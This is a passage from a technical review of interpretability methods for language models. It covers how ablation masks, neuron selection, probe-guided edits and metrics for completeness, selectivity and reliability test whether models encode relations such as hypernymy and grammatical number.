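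The terms that protect other knowledge are essential. In a test on three sets of facts, the full method raised perplexity by 378 on the target facts and by 1.6 on other facts. Without the term that protects other facts, perplexity rose by 21,141 on the target facts and by 1,698 on the others. Evidently, suppressing facts in general is easier than suppressing only a few hypernymy facts.

For the WordNet sets, the "other facts" are also hypernymy facts. The experiment removed some hypernymy facts and kept the rest, so it did not isolate hypernymy. To do that, one could train a mask to suppress a broad sample of hypernymy facts and protect facts about other relations, then test it on hypernymy facts held out of training.

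GPT-2 small also predicted the target facts poorly even before the removal. It ranked the correct word about 45th on average before the removal and about 366th afterwards, so the mask mostly made poor guesses worse. A later test by Bayazit and colleagues is more persuasive. They removed the weights tied to facts needed for 363 questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and then trained the model on other CommonsenseQA questions. Accuracy on the 363 questions was 3.6 to 14.4 points lower than without the removal, depending on the training method. Removing random weights instead had effects ranging from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 2.4.

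### Choosing units by correlation or by effect

Liu and colleagues chose neurons whose activity correlated with a relation, without first checking whether switching them off changed the model's answers. When the answers did change, that was a real finding, because the search hadn't guaranteed it. But as with probes, a search by correlation can pick units that the model doesn't use and miss others that it does.

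One Llama 2 result illustrates the second risk. The model multiplies together the outputs of two of the three matrices in each MLP, "gate" and "up", so setting either output to zero silences the same unit. Yet choosing all 3,000 neurons from the gate matrices worked about as well as the main method, while choosing them all from the up matrices had little effect. The search must therefore have found different units, probably because it selects only for high outputs, whereas an up output can also matter by being strongly negative. Hirlimann and colleagues likewise found that the results depend on which internal signal the search uses.

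Neurons may also be the wrong unit to intervene on. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that features from sparse autoencoders influence a model's expression of facts more strongly than neurons do.

Choosing units by the effect of removing them ensures that they matter but, as with DAS, makes success on the training facts much less informative. Bayazit and colleagues measured suppression on the same facts they had used to train the mask. The stronger evidence is that suppression also worked with 20 new wordings, and that the model retained other facts, including ones not used to train the mask.

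A search that selects units by their effect can also pick up units that the model needs for other tasks involving the same relation. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal makes a model less likely to be misled by a distracting fact in the prompt. Removing heads found using a single relation, such as a country and its capital, damaged ordinary completions more than removing heads found using a mixture of relations. The single-relation search may have picked some heads that the model needs to recall capitals.

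### When removal changes nothing

The Llama 2 study shows how redundancy can hide a unit's role. Across all 12 relations, there were 103 test questions that the 7B model answered correctly with the top 1,000 neurons switched off but incorrectly with the top 3,000 off. When Liu and colleagues switched off only the 2,000 extra neurons, the model got 25 of the 103 wrong. It failed on the other 78 only when both groups were off. Someone who tested each group separately would have concluded that neither mattered for those 78 questions.

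The two groups don't have to hold the same information. If the right answer leads by 3 points and each group contributes 2, the model still gives the right answer after losing either group, but not after losing both. Ranking neurons by the effect of removing them one at a time would miss this shared support, whereas a mask trained on many units together can find it.

Bayazit and colleagues found even stronger signs of redundancy. They trained three masks for the same facts from different random starting points, and any two shared only 3 to 4% of their combined weights, compared with about 0.6% expected by chance. Removing one mask's weights raised perplexity on the target facts by 379 on average, and removing the weights of all three raised it by 1,984. Removing only the weights that all three shared raised it by 8. Removing a mask's weights can therefore suppress a fact even when weights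 outside the mask also support it.

Removing every copy of a fact is likely to have side effects. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes separate sets of neurons that store the same fact and also help to store other facts. In GPT-2, switching off all three sets for a fact raised perplexity on other facts by 45, compared with less than 1 for a single set.

Compensation is a different problem. After an ablation, later parts of the model can change their behaviour and restore some of the lost result. These parts might do nothing in a normal run, so a search by correlation wouldn't find them. Liu and colleagues relate their results to earlier evidence of such self-repair but didn't measure whether other neurons became more active after the ablation.

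The choice of facts also matters, because an experiment limited to famous facts could miss neurons that the model needs for rarer ones. Llama 2's training data are not public, so Liu and colleagues counted how often each fact's subject and object occur together in a public collection of 3 trillion tokens. For most relations, the facts that the model still recalled after the ablation were more common than those it didn't, though the difference was statistically significant only in the 13B model (*p* = 0.03, against 0.11 in the 7B model).

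A model that still answers "device" after losing its supposed hypernymy units may still be using hypernymy. Injecting the units into another prompt and checking whether the model answers with a category would test whether the units can influence the answer at all. Removing more units could expose a backup mechanism, but only a limited number can be removed from the 7B model before performance on other relations also drops, which begins somewhere between 3,000 and 10,000 neurons.

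## Measuring whether an intervention was complete and selective

Canby and colleagues score the edited hidden state for completeness (how fully the property under test changed) and selectivity (how little another property changed). They do this because you can't tell from the model's answers alone whether an edit missed part of the relation under test or damaged something else.

### Checking the edit with a second probe

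An attack follows the gradient of a probe, so it will nearly always appear successful when measured with that probe. Canby and colleagues check the result with a validation probe that plays no part in the edit. They train it on different sentences, using only unedited states, and then apply it to the edited ones.

The test case is subject-verb agreement. In "the boy with the keys ____ the door", the edit should change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", without changing that of "keys", the noun just before the blank. One validation probe reads the subject's number from the model's state at the blank, and another reads the second noun's number. In the final layer, the probes were 97.3% and 94.4% accurate, respectively.

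In ordinary text, the grammatical number of the subject is correlated with that of the second noun. In test sentences that have a second noun, that noun is plural about 29% of the time after a plural subject and 14% of the time after a singular one. A probe trained on such text could partly predict one number from the other, so the validation probes are trained on a sample in which the two are roughly independent.

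Let *p* be the probabilities that the first validation probe gives to the values of the property under test, and *q* the probabilities that the second gives to the values of the other property. The scores are

completeness = 1 − *d*(*p* after the edit, *p* intended)

selectivity = 1 − *d*(*q* after the edit, *q* before the edit) / *m*

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

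The distance *d* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The divisor *m* is the largest distance an edit could produce, which is 1 minus the smallest probability in *q* before the edit. The intended *p* gives the new value a probability of 1 for a replacement, and gives every value the same probability for a removal. With two values, the distance from equal probabilities is at most 0.5, so the removal formula doubles it to make the score run from 0 to 1.

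Here is an example with made-up probabilities, for an edit that should make "boy" plural:

| Validation probe | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of "boy" | Singular 0.95, plural 0.05 | Singular 0.10, plural 0.90 |
| Number of "keys" | Singular 0.20, plural 0.80 | Singular 0.40, plural 0.60 |

The first probe's prediction ends up 0.10 away from complete certainty in "plural", so completeness is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. The second probe's prediction moves by 0.20 out of a possible 0.80, so selectivity is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 / (0.90 + 0.75), or about 0.82.

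Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either score is low. If the edit did nothing to the sentence above, completeness would be 0.05, selectivity 1 and reliability about 0.10. *RAVEL* instead takes the ordinary average of its Cause and Iso scores, so an edit that does nothing scores about 48 out of 100.

### Four methods in BERT's final layer

Each method has a setting that controls its strength, such as the limit *ε* for FGSM or the number of deleted directions for INLP. Canby and colleagues tried a range of settings and found that stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective. The table gives the scores in BERT's final layer at each method's most reliable setting.

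| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Replaces, using linear classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replaces, using a neural probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes, using linear classifiers | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Removes, using a linear search | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

PGD and a combination of several other attacks both had a reliability of 0.51, slightly below FGSM.

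A selectivity of 0.40 means that, on average, FGSM moved the probe for the second noun 60% as far as it could go. Davies and colleagues used the same attack in the same layer when they tested 14 relations in BERT, and edits to the other relations replaced most of the words that should have stayed. The properties and size limits differ between the two studies, but poor selectivity in this layer is a plausible reason for much of that damage.

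A good score like AlterRep's requires an intervention to preserve only one other property, which is a weak requirement. Suppose a researcher replaced the entire state with one from an unrelated sentence, chosen only because its subject had the opposite number. Completeness would be close to 1. Most second nouns in the test sentences are singular, so by the published counts the two sentences would have second nouns of the same number about 65% of the time. If both validation probes were confident and correct, selectivity would be about 0.65 and reliability about 0.79. That reliability is not far below AlterRep's and well above FGSM's, even though the swap would discard the verb's meaning and everything else about the original sentence.

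### Other layers and other models

BERT's final layer was unusual for this comparison. The gradient attacks were more reliable than every linear method in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep led only in layers 10 to 12. In the final layers of four other models, the attacks had a clear lead. The table gives reliability for the three methods that Canby and colleagues ran on all five models. Pythia is a family of open models in several sizes.

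| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| AlterRep | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| FGSM | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

One explanation is that middle layers encode number in a way that linear methods partly miss, while the final layer has to make it linearly readable for the output. This fits the BERT results. It also fits Pythia-160M, where the linear methods worked better in the first and last layers than in between, but not GPT-2, where INLP and AlterRep became much less reliable in the final layer.

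The comparison could also be unfair because the validation probes behind these figures are small neural networks, like the probes that the attacks follow, which might give the attacks an advantage. Canby and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer comparison in BERT and Pythia-160M with linear validation probes and got nearly the same ranking. The main difference was a smaller lead for AlterRep in BERT's last layers. The attacks' advantage therefore doesn't depend on both probes having the same architecture.

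Researchers testing relations can't choose one method and apply it everywhere. Davies and colleagues attacked only the final layer of BERT, which was among the few places where gradient attacks did worse than a linear alternative. Attacking an earlier layer might have left more of the other relations intact, but later layers might then have repaired the damage.

### Is removal bound to score badly?

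INLP and R-LACE, which remove information from a representation, were the most selective methods in BERT but the least complete. Canby and colleagues object to removal in principle. Every noun in an English sentence is either singular or plural, so no sentence corresponds to a representation in which the subject has no number, and it is unclear how a model should behave when given one. Replacing singular with plural avoids this problem because BERT has seen many plural subjects.

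The same objection applies to the paper's score for removal. After a perfect removal, the validation probe should give singular and plural 50% each. But it was trained only on sentences whose subjects had a number, so it was never trained to output 50% when the number is missing, and a nonlinear probe might output almost anything. About 70% of the test sentences have singular subjects. If a probe output that proportion whenever the number was missing, it would be 0.2 away from the goal after a perfect removal, and completeness would be only 0.6.

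Canby and colleagues defend the 50% goal by separating two uses of removal. When the purpose is to hide a property from a classifier that will train on the edited states, the right goal is 70%, because the classifier can learn how common each value is. In an intervention, the model is frozen and can't learn this, so the edited states should not favor either value. This is reasonable as a definition, but the validation probe and the model's later layers may respond differently to the same unfamiliar state, so the probe's output is weak evidence of how the model will respond.

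A removal could also receive too high a completeness score. Suppose an edit shrinks the information about number to 1% of its original size. The probe might then give "singular" a probability of 51% for singular subjects and 49% for plural ones, which counts as a completeness of 0.98. BERT could still choose the right verb nearly every time, because its choice depends only on which form scores higher. Training a new probe on the edited states would show that the information remains, but the validation procedure does not allow this.

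Removal can still do well on this test, however. INLP reached a reliability of 0.84 in Pythia-1.4B, which requires a completeness of at least 0.73 even if selectivity was perfect. Validation probes can therefore give fairly balanced outputs after a removal, so INLP's 0.33 in BERT probably means that it left a good deal of readable information behind.

Even if every sentence has a number, the words around the blank don't always determine it. In "The sheep ____ in the field", the subject could be singular or plural. BERT's states at such blanks would show how it behaves without information about number, which is close to the intended result of removing that information. Adding these sentences to the validation probe's training data, with both labels equally common, would also train the probe to output 50% in such cases. Hypernymy has no equally simple fix, because a prompt that asks for a category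 always has some category as its answer.

### Completeness and the choice of verb

Before any edit, BERT gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in 98.6% of the test sentences. AlterRep and the gradient attacks could reverse nearly all of these choices, while INLP and R-LACE had less effect. Canby and colleagues take this to suggest that more complete edits influence behaviour more strongly.

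Part of the gap, though, comes from the methods' different aims. If a model relies on number, a perfect replacement should make it choose the wrong form every time, so accuracy should fall to nearly zero. A perfect removal should make it guess, so accuracy should fall only to about 50%. Replacement would therefore appear to have about twice the effect even if both edits were perfect.

In Pythia-160M, the gradient attacks changed the most answers when their limit was above the value that gave the highest reliability. At that setting, completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity was much lower. A researcher who chose the limit by looking only at the answers would therefore pick an edit that needlessly damaged other information. Earlier studies had no good rule for choosing an intervention's strength. Choosing the strength with the highest reliability is a clear improvement, as long as the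 validation probes measure the right things.

In the final layer, a validation probe trained to detect whether the subject is plural could just as well have learned to detect whether BERT is about to choose a plural verb. BERT chooses the right form so consistently that the two labels are almost the same. If so, high completeness would mean only that the edit had changed the verb BERT chooses, and the close link between completeness and the model's answers would be nearly automatic.

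### Editing through the model's own output

Khorasani and colleagues deliberately use the link between a property and the output words. In their method, hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI), the researcher names two words, such as "is" and "are", and the method moves the hidden state in the direction that most increases the second word's score relative to the first's. HDMI doesn't train a probe to guide the edit.

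In the final layer, this needs almost no computation. The model scores each word by multiplying the hidden state by a vector for that word and adding a constant. The gradient of the difference between the two scores is then just the difference between the two vectors:

*h*′ = *h* + *n* *α* (*w*(are) − *w*(is))

The experiments used *n* = 30 steps of size *α* = 1. Because the direction is constant in this layer, the 30 steps are equivalent to one step 30 times as long. If the difference between the two vectors has length 0.5, the edit raises the score of "are" relative to "is" by 30 × 0.5², or 7.5, which multiplies the odds of "are" over "is" by about 1,800. Unlike FGSM, the edit has no size limit.

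Lowering the old word's score made the intervention more complete. On the Wikipedia sentences that Canby and colleagues had used, a version that only raised the new word's score had a completeness of 0.74 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.94 for the full method. Selectivity was 0.81 for both.

Khorasani and colleagues compared HDMI with AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on these sentences and on 12 tasks from CausalGym, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical property. For example, changing "John walked because" to "Jane walked because" should change the continuation from "he" to "she". They edited the final layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and of Pythia-70M, a very small model. The table gives some of the more informative results in the form completeness / selectivity / reliability.

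| Task | Model | HDMI | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences | Llama 3 | 0.94 / 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.58 / 0.33 / 0.42 |
| Verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences | Pythia-70M | 0.93 / 0.85 / 0.89 | 0.44 / 1.00 / 0.61 |
| Agreement of reflexive pronouns after a prepositional phrase | Llama 3 | 0.99 / 0.83 / 0.90 | 0.53 / 0.99 / 0.69 |
| Gap in the subject position left by an earlier question word | Llama 3 | 1.00 / 0.47 / 0.63 | 0.92 / 1.00 / 0.96 |
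| Gap in the subject position left by an earlier question word | Pythia-70M | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1.00 / 0.51 |

HDMI was nearly always complete, and on the Wikipedia sentences it was the most reliable of the four methods in both models. In Llama 3, it was more reliable than FGSM on five of the 13 tasks, tied on four and less reliable on four. In Pythia-70M, it was more reliable on nine, tied on three and less reliable on one.

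When FGSM was more selective, it was often because it had changed the target property too little. With reflexive pronouns in Llama 3, it preserved the other property almost perfectly but moved the target property only halfway to its intended value. On the gap task in Llama 3, however, FGSM changed the target property almost completely and left the other property intact, whereas HDMI disturbed it considerably. A direction that separates two output words can evidently also carry other information.

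FGSM may work better on verb agreement than its scores suggest. Khorasani and colleagues tried only three limits for the attacks (0.5, 1 and 10), all at least five times the 0.1 that Davies and colleagues used. Canby and colleagues had tried 29 limits between 0.005 and 5, and got a reliability of 0.93 for FGSM in Pythia-160M on the same kind of sentence, compared with 0.61 in Pythia-70M. The probes that guided the attacks in Pythia-70M were also weak on some tasks, with an accuracy of about 70% before the researchers gave them more training data. HDMI doesn't depend on such probes, which Khorasani and colleagues fairly count as an advantage, but this means the comparison is partly between HDMI and badly trained probes.

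The selectivity scores on CausalGym are also less informative than they seem. The property Khorasani and colleagues chose to preserve was the type of the most recent preposition within the last 12 tokens ("of", "in", "with", "by", another preposition, or none, as in "John walked because"). On four of the 12 tasks, including the one about gender, every method had a selectivity of exactly 1.0000 in both models. The most likely explanation is that the label never varied within those tasks, so the validation probe learned to give the same output for any state. These are also the four tasks on which HDMI and FGSM tied in Llama 3.

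### What an output edit can't test

Khorasani and colleagues judge their edits only by validation probes and don't measure how the model's output changed. This makes sense given the method, because the edit raises the score of "are" above that of "is" by construction. For the same reason, a final-layer HDMI edit can't test whether the model uses grammatical number to choose the verb. The edit changes the verbs' scores directly, so the verb would switch even in a model that chose verbs by some other cue.

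HDMI could make BERT answer "plant" instead of "device" to the laser prompt. A hypernymy probe might then no longer detect the relation between "laser" and "device", especially if it relies on whether the state at the blank favours the candidate word. Completeness would be high even though the experiment had revealed nothing about hypernymy. The method is less circular in earlier layers, because the gradient passes through the rest of the model, but the gradient can still follow whichever route affects the two words most, including word association.

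*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) suggests checking for this problem by reporting the cosine between the direction of an edit and the vectors for the output words. A high cosine would suggest that the edit mainly promotes certain words. For HDMI in the final layer, the cosine with *w*(are) − *w*(is) is 1 by definition, but the check could detect a probe attack that unintentionally does the same thing. The paper also recommends comparing the spread of a model's answers before and after an edit to see whether the edit merely forces one answer.

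An intervention that changes only a model's words can appear to have changed the underlying property. Khorasani and colleagues used a text-editing version of HDMI to change "his" to "her" in "the boy with the red shirt took his own bag". The output kept "the boy" but had "her own bag", and the next sentence began with "She". They take the "She" as a sign that the edit had fully changed the gender in the hidden state. But "her" was already in the text by then, and any model given that text might continue with "She".

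### From two numbers to many relations

For relations, measuring completeness has a clear advantage over looking at the model's answers because it doesn't require a replacement for "device". A validation probe only has to detect whether the state still encodes the relation.

Selectivity is much harder to extend. Canby and colleagues chose two properties with two values each to keep the test simple, and they list tasks with more properties and values as future work. With 14 relations, selectivity would have to be measured on the other 13, and it would be safer to report the worst score alongside the average.

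*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) changed features from sparse autoencoders one at a time and measured the effect on many concepts. The intended concept usually responded, but even with the best autoencoders, so did many unrelated ones. Some features were highly selective, but average selectivity was low, and the correlations between features and concepts had not indicated this. A test that measured only one unrelated concept could easily have missed these side effects.

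An example in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) also shows that measured selectivity depends on which concepts are tested. In two dimensions, two concepts can have perpendicular directions, but three can't all be perpendicular to each other, so an edit along one of the three must affect at least one other. Selectivity would still look perfect if the test included only a perpendicular pair. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) identifies a similar gap in a 2025 steering benchmark. That benchmark also reports a harmonic mean, but of scores for fluency, following instructions and the presence of the intended concept, so it doesn't test effects on other concepts.

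The balanced training data would also be difficult to reproduce. Balancing two kinds of grammatical number requires enough sentences for each of the four combinations of singular and plural. Fourteen relations form 91 pairs, and some, such as HasA and PartOf, can't be made independent. Validation probes for those two would partly detect the same information, so an edit to one relation would get a low selectivity score even if it changed only what it should.

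The most serious risk is that the validation probe makes the same mistake as the probe under attack. Training it on different sentences guards against accidents of one training run, and changing its architecture guards against a preference for one kind of encoding, but neither helps if both training sets permit the same shortcut. The relation probes of Davies and colleagues, for example, could have relied only on whether a word fits the blank. If both probes did this, an attack that made "device" a poor fit would lead both to indicate that hypernymy was gone, even if the representations still encoded it.

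The measurement of selectivity would also be wrong, because validation probes for other relations would change their outputs if they had learned the same shortcut. The validation probe therefore needs different kinds of examples as well as different sentences. For hypernymy, these examples should include false pairs linked by another relation, such as "laser" and "surgery", and true pairs that rarely occur together, such as "laser" and "artefact".

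## Why one relation is hard to isolate

Suppose an edit changes the country that a model gives for a city, and the model's answer about the continent changes too. A results table would list this as an off-relation effect, but there are at least three possible explanations:

- The probe may be misleading. If it learned to read the country partly from features that encode the continent, an edit that follows the probe will change both, even if the model stores them separately.
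- The model may use a shared mechanism, such as one set of neurons that retrieves both facts.
- The continent may be an implied fact. If the model works out the continent from the country, even a perfect edit to the country should change both.

The damage to untargeted relations that Davies and colleagues found in BERT and RoBERTa could have come from any of three causes. The probe may have been misleading, which would be a fault in the experiment. The relations may share a mechanism, which would be a finding about the model. Or the edit may have changed a fact implied by the one it targeted, which would be a sign that the edit worked.

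### Why a probe uses features it doesn't need

If a relation is perfectly readable, one might expect a probe to ignore everything else, because other features can't improve its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a linear probe will use other features anyway under these conditions:

1. The hidden state divides cleanly into features that depend on the property and other features.
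2. The property's own features are enough to classify every training example correctly.
3. Consider the examples closest to the boundary of a probe that uses only the property's own features. For these examples, the other features also predict the label.
4. Training picks the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example. (Logistic regression approaches this boundary if it trains for long enough.)

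The proof also assumes that the boundary passes through the origin. Here is a made-up example with four word pairs, one feature for the relation and one for word association:

| Does the relation hold? | Relation feature | Association feature | Distance to boundary, relation feature only | Distance to boundary, both features equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Yes | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
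| No | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| No | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both boundaries classify all four pairs correctly, but the one that uses both features has the wider margin, so training converges on it. Association alone can't separate true pairs from false ones here, because it is positive for one of each. The probe uses association only because its sign matches the label for the two pairs nearest the boundary.

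The general proof takes a probe that uses only the property's features and then tilts it slightly towards the other features. This moves the examples nearest the boundary away from it. Some more distant examples may move closer, but they stay outside the old margin if the tilt is small enough.

If INLP deletes the direction that this probe uses, the association coordinate becomes (*a* − *r*)/2, where *r* is the relation feature and *a* is the association feature. For a pair with *r* = 3 and *a* = 1, the association coordinate changes from 1 to −1, which flips any answer that depends on its sign. Such an answer now depends on the relation that INLP was supposed to remove, even though the two features started out in separate coordinates.

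### Deleting a property that the model ignores

To test this on real data, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples where the property did not help with the task. One classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradictions often contain words like "never", so the researchers trained it only on examples that either all contained such words or all lacked them. They then used INLP to delete the information about negation, without retraining the classifier.

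Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, whereas a precise deletion would have left it unchanged. Accuracy also fell below 60% on two tasks with tweets, where the deleted properties were the author's gender and race.

Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and INLP was used to remove information about sentence length. When the number-word and length labels agreed for 80% of sentences, accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before INLP was applied.

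An experiment like *Amnesic Probing* could therefore lead researchers to conclude that a model uses a property when it doesn't. Deleting random directions as a control wouldn't reveal the mistake, because random directions rarely line up with the features needed for the task.

Canby and colleagues reply that this evidence concerns linear removal, in settings where the aim is to stop a model from being fine-tuned to use the property. They are right that the tests don't cover replacement methods, but their point about fine-tuning doesn't apply to the experiments described above, where the classifier stayed frozen during and after the deletion. A fairer objection is that these classifiers had been trained for one narrow task, whereas a cloze prompt tests a general language model.

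The proof also covers how training forms the probe, so it is relevant to replacement too. In the four-pair example, the probe gives both features equal weight, so FGSM would change association and the relation by the same amount.

Canby and colleagues removed the correlation only from the data for their validation probes. They deliberately left it in the data for the probes that guide the edits, as most researchers would have to. To check whether a guiding probe is misleading, one could train a second one on data where the other relation is held constant. If edits of the same size then cause fewer off-relation effects, the original probe was at least partly responsible. Holding the other relation constant is safer than balancing it, because the probe in the four-pair example used association even though it was balanced.

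Kumar and colleagues also propose an easier check: testing the probe on examples where the usual correlation fails. If the probe gets 60% of them right and one trained without the correlation gets 90%, the first probe's "spuriousness score" is 1 − 0.60/0.90, or 0.33. A score of 0 would mean that the correlation made no difference.

### The best direction for reading and the best direction for changing

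Even a probe that passes this check can give the wrong direction for an edit, because the best direction for predicting a property is generally not the one in which the groups' averages differ. INLP often needs many rounds for the same reason. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, (*r* + *a*, *a*), where *r* is 1 if the relation holds and −1 if it doesn't, and *a* is the strength of association. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives exactly *r*, so the best probe has the weights (1, −1). But *r* affects only the first coordinate, so the right direction for changing it is (1, 0).

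For a pair with *r* = 1 and *a* = 2, the state is (3, 2). Changing only *r* to −1 should give (1, 2). The shortest edit that makes the probe output −1 gives (2, 3) instead, the state of an unrelated pair with an association of 3. The probe outputs −1 for both states, but the edit along its weights also raises the association from 2 to 3. This happens even though the probe is perfectly accurate and has learned no shortcut.

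More generally, let Δ be the difference between the average states of the two groups, and Σ the covariance of the states within each group. If both groups follow bell curves with the same covariance, the best direction for reading is Σ⁻¹Δ. The natural candidate for changing the property is Δ itself. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between the two:

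*w* ∝ (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹Δ

In the example above, if *a* has variance *v* within each group, the formula gives (*v* + *λ*, −*v*), up to scale. This is close to (1, −1) when *λ* is much smaller than *v*, equal to (2, −1) when *λ* = *v*, and close to (1, 0) when *λ* is much larger than *v*.

Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They scaled each edit so that all directions disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. The best directions for reading ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for Δ. The best directions for changing the models' answers were closer to Δ in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, the best reading direction had 21 to 64% of the effect of Δ, but for sentiment it worked about as well.

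The mismatch can be even larger. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that adding features to the hidden state had effects only a few percent as large as the coefficients a probe gave those features.

Adding Δ may not change only the relation either. If the true pairs in the example average 2 higher in association than the false pairs, Δ is (4, 2), and adding it changes association as well. Comparing true and false pairs with the same association would give (2, 0). Sadeghi and Becker measured side effects only on neutral text, so their results don't show whether adding Δ changes related concepts.

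### Probes that read well and change nothing

Sampling noise can also lead a probe to the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied linear regression probes, which predict a number such as a birth year. They divided the hidden states into uncorrelated directions, called principal components. The probe's weight on each one is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + *λ*/*n*)

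Here *n* is the number of examples and *λ* is the strength of a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. Ordinary regression has *λ* = 0. In a finite sample, even an unrelated direction has a small accidental covariance with the target, typically the product of their standard deviations divided by √*n*. If the direction hardly varies, ordinary regression divides this covariance by an even smaller variance. The table shows an example with *n* = 10,000 and a target with a standard deviation of 1.

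| Direction | Standard deviation | Covariance with target | Weight, *λ* = 0 | Weight, *λ* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the model uses | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Unrelated and almost constant | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.00001 |

Without the penalty, the probe gives 40 times as much weight to the unrelated direction as to the useful one. An edit along this probe would mostly move the state in a direction that the model does not use.

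Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They ran interchange interventions from one person to another along the probe's direction, and compared the birth decade the model predicted with the first person's real one.

| Source of the direction | Squared error in reading the year (standardised) | Squared error in decades after the swap | Angle to the DAS direction |
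|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS, trained on the swap itself | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

Without a swap, the error was also 13.7, so the probe with the most accurate readings had no useful effect. Ridge regression reduced the typical error from about 3.7 decades to 2.7, which is still large. This partial success fits the RAVEL results, in which edits almost never produced the exact birth year.

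In Llama 2, testing on new people would have revealed the problem with the ordinary probe, because its reading error rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ridge regression. But testing on new data would not have revealed the problem in a small transformer trained on an artificial process with three hidden states, where the ordinary probe read new sequences about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe, and edits along it still had almost no effect.

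The comparison somewhat favours ridge regression, because Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that made the swap work best. But they chose from only about a dozen penalties and fitted each probe without using swap results, so the chosen probe's closeness to the DAS direction is still informative. They measured only the decade, so it's unclear whether the swap also changed other facts about the person.

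If a test of relations edited a direction that has no effect on the model's output, the edit would appear highly selective, and the model would appear not to use the relation.

### Readability during training

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) looked for the same gap during training in six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between steps 1,000 and 143,000. The tasks contrasted answer formats, and some included distracting cues or a misleading prior expectation. A probe could read the relevant variable almost perfectly in every model at every point, but the models' answers took longer to improve. The largest model's score rose from 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, to 0.91 by the end.

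Xun then added the probe's direction to the hidden state and compared the effect with that of random directions. The difference was significant in five of the 48 combinations of model and training step, and about two would be significant by chance. The probe's direction made the answers worse in four of the five, all within the first 2,000 steps, and better in one.

The edits still had no significant effect at the end of training, so there is little sign that the representations ever became causal, although the paper's subtitle states that they "become readable before they become causal". The results are better evidence that a readable direction often doesn't work for editing. Xun tried several edit strengths without success, so the problem is more likely the direction than the size of the edit. The Llama 2 results show that another direction in the same layer might have worked. The perfect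 early readings are also less impressive than they sound, because a probe that succeeds after less than 1% of training may just be detecting the wording of the prompt.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) points to a different order in two of the same models. Wang and colleagues trained probes for 12 properties, such as part of speech, and measured how sensitive the model's prediction loss was to small changes along each probe's directions, relative to a control probe with random labels. This sensitivity first peaked before the fastest rise in readability for 11 of the 12 properties in the 410-million-parameter model and for 9 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Sensitivity to small changes is weaker evidence than an intervention, and the properties differ from Xun's, but the result makes it doubtful that readability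 generally comes first.

### When several relations share a mechanism

If an intervention on one relation still affects others after the researcher has corrected the probe, a shared mechanism becomes more likely. Overlap between the neurons for two relations is only weak evidence of such a mechanism, as the experiments on Llama 2 showed.

Multi-task DAS searches directly for an edit that changes one relation but not the other. A failed search suggests that the relations share a mechanism, but a different type of edit might still succeed. The relations may also share a mechanism even if the search succeeds. Suppose a model's answer about a city's country depends on a coordinate *x*, and its answer about the city's language depends on *x* + *y*. Raising *x* by 1 and lowering *y* by 1 changes the country answer but not the language answer. The edit would get a perfect isolation score even though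 the model uses *x* for both answers.

A better test would be to run causal tracing on both relations, restoring one component at a time. If the relations share a mechanism, the components that help recover the correct answer for one should also help for the other. The mechanisms are at least partly separate if some components help only with the first relation and others only with the second. The two facts should not imply each other, so a company's CEO and its headquarters would be a better pair than a city's country and continent.

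### Facts that follow from other facts

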